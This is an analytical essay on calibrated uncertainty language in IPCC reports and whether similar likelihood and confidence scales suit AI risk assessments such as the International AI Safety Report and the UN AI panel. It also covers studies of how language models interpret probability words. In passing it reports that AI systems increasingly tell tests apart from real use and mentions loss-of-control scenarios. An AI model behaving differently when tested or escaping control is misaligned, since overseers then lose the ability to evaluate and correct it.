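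The proposal fits badly with the 2010 procedure, in which a team judges its confidence first and only then considers a probability. It also doesn't specify how much wider a range must be to raise confidence by one level. Unless the authors print both ranges, the sea wall planner still has to guess the difference between them.

### Whether the likelihoods are probabilities at all

Helgeson, Bradley and Hill treat an IPCC likelihood as a range of probabilities that a planner could use in calculations. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, doubts that it is such a range. He argues that neither of the two main senses in which statisticians use "probability" fits everything the IPCC calls a likelihood.

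In frequentist statistics, a probability is a long-run frequency. A method for calculating 90% confidence intervals produces intervals that would contain the true value 90% of the time over many uses, but this does not mean that a particular interval has a 90% chance of containing it. In Bayesian statistics, a probability is a degree of belief. The analyst starts with a prior, a set of probabilities held before seeing the data, and updates it with the data to find a range that has a 90% chance of containing the value.

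The IPCC's 2013 report took its "likely" range for the warming caused by greenhouse gases from frequentist confidence intervals and its range for climate sensitivity from Bayesian studies. The priors in those studies came from other experts, from data and models, or from mathematical formulas designed to assume as little as possible, so even the Bayesian figures were not the IPCC authors' own degrees of belief.

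Dethier uses the IPCC's finding that humans had caused 0.8 to 1.3°C of warming by 2010–2019 to counter the suggestion that a likelihood is sometimes a frequency and sometimes a degree of belief. The finding combines a Bayesian study that gave 0.89 to 1.17°C, a frequentist one that gave 0.92 to 1.30°C and a third that gave 0.94 to 1.22°C. The IPCC took the smallest range, to one decimal place, that covers all three, so the result is neither a Bayesian interval nor a frequentist one.

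Each study gave a 90% range, which would normally justify "very likely", but the authors also lowered the label for the combined range to "likely". The 2013 report had explained a similar step as an allowance for remaining sources of uncertainty. So some likelihoods already include the authors' judgment, contrary to the view of Janzwood's interviewees that a likelihood is simply the result of an analysis.

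Dethier suggests a "thin" interpretation, in which a likelihood is a score from 0 to 1 for how compatible a hypothesis is with the evidence, according to the methods the authors judge best. This lets the IPCC summarise studies that use different statistics. The drawback is that a score of 0.9 does not imply an error rate of one in ten, and a planner would need extreme care in multiplying it by the cost of a flood. Dethier thinks this drawback is smaller than it seems, since the underlying models are too idealised to give true probabilities in any case.

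This is a convincing description of how authors produce the numbers, but a less satisfactory account of what they tell readers, because the translation table labels the numbers as probabilities and few readers will see a reason to treat them as anything else. The IPCC could make the numbers fit that reading by stating the probability it thinks the evidence justifies, instead of pooling published ranges. That would give planners something closer to what Helgeson, Bradley and Hill want, but Dethier points out that the IPCC would then have to interpret research more actively than it does when it summarises.

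Dethier also offers a rule for choosing between the scales. IPCC authors should lower the likelihood if they are reasonably sure that a neglected source of error would weaken a result, and lower the confidence if they can't tell which way it would push the result. This would at least give the two adjustments different meanings, without requiring a new scale.

### How authors used the scales in three special reports

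Janzwood counted the calibrated terms in the IPCC's special reports on 1.5°C of warming (2018), on land (2019) and on the ocean and frozen regions (2019). Confidence terms made up 79%, 94% and 98.5%, respectively, of the calibrated terms in their summaries for policymakers. Terms for evidence and agreement had almost vanished from the summaries, although they still appeared in the chapters. The summaries of the two 2019 reports had about 11 calibrated terms per page, up from an average of 4.3 in the fourth assessment report.

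Changing the definition of "likely" would therefore have altered very little in these summaries. It would matter more for Working Group I, whose authors use likelihood terms much more often. In the report on 1.5°C, 71% of these terms were in one chapter, which had 42% of the report's Working Group I authors.

The interviews with 14 authors and members of the IPCC's leadership suggest why the rules produce uneven results. Some teams added the calibrated terms only after writing most of the text. One team had numerical projections for glaciers but stated "medium confidence" instead of a likelihood because the models were simple, and a member admitted that the team had not done this consistently. Authors also unintentionally used "likely" in its everyday sense, as in the land report's reference to changes in land use that "will likely be necessary". Readers can't know whether the table applies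 to such a sentence. Only two of the interviewees had worked on a Working Group I report, so the interviews provide little evidence about the authors who use the likelihood scale most.

Janzwood recommended clarifying the existing rules before replacing them. Under this proposal, authors would name the analysis behind each likelihood and state separately how confident they are in the finding. Each chapter team would also decide at the start how to turn evidence and agreement into a confidence level.

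### What the IPCC has changed

The IPCC kept the 2010 guidance note for its sixth cycle so that the fifth and sixth reports would be consistent and authors could work with rules they knew. The sixth report was the first major report in over 20 years without revised guidance.

The IPCC has so far not replaced the 2010 guidance note in its seventh assessment cycle. For the December 2024 meeting that planned the next assessment, the IPCC's leaders chose nine topics that cut across the working groups, and participants suggested three more. The list in a background paper on the meeting (IPCC, 2025) includes scenarios and approaches to risk assessment but not uncertainty language. In September 2025, *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments* (Al Khourdajie, 2025) still described the 2010 note as the guide IPCC authors use to judge confidence.

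The IPCC could still revise the definitions. Skea and colleagues wrote in their 2026 briefing that the IPCC should review its procedures every five years and that a review was due. The workshop they were preparing for was also meant to recommend how systematic reviews, which search and select studies by a fixed protocol, could strengthen the assessment of uncertainty. But the physical-science volume already has a full draft, and its writers would have to recheck the judgments in it if the definitions changed.

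The IPCC also has not made it a rule to print percentages beside its likelihood terms. Its 2021 findings on human-caused warming and climate sensitivity use "likely" and "very likely" without percentages. The first report of the IPCC's seventh cycle, on cities, is due in March 2027.

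## Likelihood and confidence words in assessments of AI

The *International AI Safety Report* is the nearest thing to an IPCC report on artificial intelligence. Countries at a summit at Bletchley Park in England agreed in November 2023 to support it, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with shorter Key Updates in between. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate experts to comment on the drafts. Unlike the IPCC's member governments, they do not approve the text line by line, and the writing team has the final say.

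The team often uses the word "likely", but gives no definition in the places where a reader would look for one.

### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the executive summary of the second edition that general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks". Neither the introduction nor the glossary defines "likely", "likelihood" or "confidence". The glossary defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm, but the report has no fixed way of expressing that probability.

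The International AI Safety Report 2026 uses "likely" for forecasts, estimates about the present and guesses about the past. It says that adoption rates "likely" remain below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, and that OpenAI "likely" trained GPT-5 with less computing power than GPT-4.5. An IPCC author could use the word in all three ways, but only for a probability of at least 66%.

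The first edition has no definition in its introduction or glossary either. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) explains that scientists were still forming a consensus, so it often takes no confident view. On "loss of control", a scenario in which AI systems escape human control with no clear way to regain it, the first edition reports three opinions about the next several years. Some experts call it implausible, some call it likely, and some give it a modest likelihood but think it deserves attention because it would be so severe. Without a scale, it's hard to know how much these experts disagree, since "likely" could mean 55% or 95%, and "modest" could mean 1% or 20%.

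The October 2025 Key Update, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, defines no scale of its own.

The 2026 edition conveys uncertainty in other ways. Its sections list evidence gaps, such as researchers' inability to predict when AI systems will gain particular abilities, and describe disagreements. Some economists, for example, expect new jobs to make up for those lost to AI, while others expect large falls in employment and wages. IPCC teams also judge confidence from evidence and agreement, but the 2026 edition assigns no levels, so a reader can't compare the support for two findings.

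Bengio and colleagues use four scenarios for AI capabilities in 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In these scenarios, progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. If it stalls, AI systems quickly do tasks that take people hours but still need a lot of human support. If it accelerates, they match or surpass people at cognitive tasks. Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible and give no probabilities. "Plausible" is little help to a government that wants to prepare for the most probable scenario or insure against one with a 5% chance.

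The 2026 edition also includes numerical forecasts, which can be checked against results, unlike the sentence about cognitive tasks. Some come from experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute, who gave a 50% chance that AI would solve 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test, by 2027, and 75% of them by 2030. But the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) reports that the best score had already reached 88% in 2026. The forecasts and the score may not cover the same problems, since the 88% is for the test's first three tiers. Even good forecasters should expect results to beat half of their 50% forecasts, but passing the 2030 mark about four years early suggests that these experts expected much slower progress.

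Readers can also see disagreements in numerical estimates that they would miss if forecasters used only words. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would speed up enough to fit six years of advances into two. The median was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record. Both groups could have called this "unlikely" under the IPCC's definition.

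### The UN panel's preliminary report

The UN General Assembly set up its own scientific panel on AI in 2025, with a mandate to document scientific consensus and disagreement. The panel has 40 members, and Bengio is one of its two chairs. The panel's preliminary report of July 2026 has no scale for likelihood or confidence in its executive summary or opening sections, where readers of IPCC reports would expect one.

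The panel writes that national security concerns "will likely" restrict access to the most powerful models, and that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". "May" means only that such outcomes are possible. Similarly, Bengio says in the press release from the United Nations (2026) that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Someone who puts the chance of such harm at 0.1% could agree with him, as could someone who puts it at 50%.

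The panel plans to report regularly and hopes governments will be able to compare its findings across regions. The IPCC wrote common rules for much the same reason. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, so it still has time to define its terms, and other assessments show that this can be simple. Readers of a Canadian climate assessment can learn from a single figure, changingclimate.ca's *Confidence levels and likelihood statements used in this report*, that its terms are the IPCC's. The international biodiversity panel, IPBES, also has calibrated language, as Kause and colleagues point out.

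### "Likely" on three scales

Some assessments of AI do define their terms. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, uses British intelligence analysts' "probability yardstick", which assigns a probability range to each of seven terms. The October 2025 Key Update quotes an NCSC forecast that by 2027 AI will "almost certainly (95-100% confidence)" make cyber offence more effective. This verbal-numerical format lets readers understand the forecast without looking up the yardstick.

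"Confidence" here means a probability, which the IPCC would call a likelihood. A reader used to IPCC reports might think the NCSC was rating its evidence. A few lines later, Bengio and colleagues write that the time to fix a software flaw after it is disclosed "will likely" shrink further, and cite the NCSC again, this time with no range. It's unclear whether "likely" is the yardstick's term or the writers' own word.

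This matters because "likely" covers a different range of probabilities on each scale. The table applies three of these scales to the sentence about AI automating a wide range of cognitive tasks. The third comes from Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which sets the standards for US intelligence analysts.

| | IPCC | British yardstick | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range for "likely" | 66 to 100% | 55 to 75% | 55 to 80% |
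| Chance that AI does not automate these tasks | 0 to 34% | 25 to 45% | 20 to 45% |
| Term for a probability of 60% | More likely than not, or about as likely as not | Likely | Likely |
| Term for a probability of 78% | Likely | None (the yardstick has gaps between terms) | Likely |
| Term for a probability of 90% | Very likely (though "likely" is also true) | Highly likely | Very likely |

Only probabilities from 66 to 75% count as "likely" on all three scales. Suppose an education ministry reads that office jobs are "likely" to be automated and is deciding whether to redesign its training for them. On the two intelligence scales, "likely" means there is at least a one in five chance that the automation won't happen. The IPCC's definition sets no such minimum, because its range runs up to 100%.

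The intelligence scales are also closer to ordinary usage. Budescu's American volunteers typically put "likely" at 67%, which is almost exactly in the middle of the ICD 203 range.

ICD 203 also forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, so it would not allow the IPCC's "likely, medium confidence."

None of these scales would make the sentence about cognitive tasks testable, because it has no date and doesn't specify how many tasks make a "wide range" or how well a system must do them. Some readers might think it has already come true. The InterAcademy Council's committee found the same vagueness in some of the IPCC's statements. The sentence would need a year, a list of tasks and a standard of performance before a probability would mean anything.

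### Whether an IPCC-style scale would suit AI risks

A defined scale can be used for AI risks even though the evidence is thin and experts are divided, because the IPCC's 2010 guidance note has rules for such cases. Loss of control would probably rate as "limited evidence, low agreement". Under criterion A, an assessment would report those two ratings and explain what the outcome depends on, without giving a confidence level or probability. AI's help with biological weapons might get similar treatment, since the Key Update describes the evidence as limited and contested.

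Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on harms from AI-generated media as robust, so a team following the IPCC's guidance note could give a confidence level or state the harms as fact. AI could raise or lower total employment, so the team would describe the conditions for each outcome. The FrontierMath forecasts could count as likelihoods, because the note allows probabilities that come from asking experts. But after the 2026 scores, the team would have trouble claiming high confidence in the forecasts, so it would have to print a lower confidence level beside each one.

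Calibrated language would mainly help readers compare assessments over time. The executive summary of the 2025 edition gives the range of expert opinion on loss of control. The 2026 summary reports that systems are improving in relevant areas and more often tell tests apart from real use. Both summaries state that current systems could not cause loss of control. Readers can't tell from comparing the two whether experts think the danger has grown.

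Shared labels also let outsiders study many findings at once. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) tests language models on a dataset of IPCC statements, each with its confidence level, a kind of dataset that nobody could build from the AI reports.

*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) makes a related proposal. Instead of giving a 40% chance that a model will produce inaccurate information, an evaluator might give a range of 25 to 50%, from the chance of two heads in two coin tosses to the chance of heads in one. The evaluator would also describe how strong the underlying knowledge is, much as the IPCC pairs likelihood with confidence. The paper stresses that this description is meant to help decision makers, not to grade the assessment. This may reassure authors who worry that "low confidence" sounds like an admission of poor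 work.

The speed of AI development is a more serious difficulty than thin evidence. Climate sensitivity hardly changes between IPCC reports, so a narrower range means scientists know more about it. AI systems can change between the writing of a report and its publication. Work on the 2025 International AI Safety Report ended on 5 December 2024. Before it was published, OpenAI announced much better test results for a new model, o3, and the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, added a note asking people to read the risk assessments with this in mind. If a risk moved from "unlikely" to "likely" between editions, readers would not know whether researchers had better evidence or the systems had become more dangerous. Reports could reduce this confusion by stating which systems and what date each likelihood applies to.

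AI risks also depend on what companies and governments decide to do. Climate scientists handle the same problem by estimating the warming that would follow from a given path of emissions. The OECD's scenarios describe how capable AI becomes, but that is one of the things policymakers most want a probability for, so the scenarios can't be used in quite the same way. Authors could still estimate the chance of a given harm in each scenario, but they have little evidence about how much harm to expect at a given level of capability.

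The word "confidence" would also cause misunderstanding. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats confidence as the probability, from 0 to 1, that the argument adequately supports a claim, such as that releasing the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The IPCC forbids using "confidence" to mean a probability, but AI researchers who read "medium confidence" might well take it for a probability of about 50%.

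Rating evidence and agreement looks worthwhile for AI assessments now, since their writers already collect both and the ratings don't require a probability. Likelihood words suit fewer findings, those with a date and a measurable outcome. Unlike the IPCC, AI assessments have no past reports tied to a table of likelihood ranges, so their writers could choose ranges closer to ordinary usage without making old findings harder to compare with new ones.

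### Probability words from language models

Many people now encounter words such as "likely" when they ask chatbots about a medical treatment or an investment. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) tested 19 language models on 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". They asked each model ten times what probability each expression conveys and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people.

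On average, the models ranked the words in the same order as people and gave nearly the same values for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They read most of the other words as more probable than people did. The largest gap was for "possible", at about 51% for the models and 37% for people. This upward shift differs from regressive reading because it moves "unlikely" towards 50% but "likely" away from it. Petridis and colleagues suspect that the shift is larger for negative words such as "unlikely", but the difference averaged only about 2 percentage points and they regard it as unproven.

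The researchers also tested whether each model converts between numbers and words consistently. They gave it a number from 0 to 100 and asked for a matching word, then separately asked what number that word means. If a model turns 80% into "likely" and "likely" into 72%, its error is 8 points. The average error ranged from 4.49 points for GPT-5.5 to 27.71 for Llama3-8B, a small model. Always answering 50 would give an average error of about 25 points, and four of the 19 models did worse. Most of the larger models had average errors below 8 points.

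Asking a model to explain its answers usually made them more consistent, but it didn't bring them closer to people's answers and sometimes made them worse. For example, one small model's explanation of "impossible" once led it to assign the word a probability of 90%.

These tests used words on their own. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work by Belem and others, who found that, in sentences, a model gives the same probability word a higher value when it treats the statement as true than when it doesn't. People do this too, but much less. A chatbot that summarises an IPCC finding might therefore shift its meaning towards what the model already treats as true.

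In *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil tested nine models on the opposite task, choosing a word for a probability. The models received lists of 100 simulated risk estimates, in settings from floods to restaurant recommendations. They picked one of seven likelihood words, all IPCC terms, and one of seven words for how certain the prediction was. A score from 0 to 1 measured whether stronger words went with higher values, with a penalty for words a model never used.

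GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood. Its word choices were on average 8 percentage points from the middle of reference ranges taken partly from the IPCC. The next best model scored 0.78, and most of the others, mainly small models, did much worse. All nine models tended to choose words that were too strong, though GPT-5.4 did so by only about 1 point.

This seems to conflict with the conclusion of Petridis and colleagues. They expect people to underestimate what a chatbot means by "unlikely" or "likely", because the models attach higher numbers to these words than people do. If models also choose words that are too strong, people may overestimate instead. The two studies used different tasks and standards of comparison, so it isn't clear which error is more common in real conversations. Neither study gave the models a table of definitions, and both predate the leading models of late 2026.

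No model scored above 0.40 for certainty, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. The low scores may be partly due to the test, because all the simulated predictions were fairly precise. For a risk near 50%, the standard deviation was about 7 percentage points in the least certain case and under 2 in the most certain. Little in these predictions justified the phrase "completely uncertain", but a model lost points if it never used it. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues measured certainty by the spread of the estimates instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57, still far below its score for likelihood.
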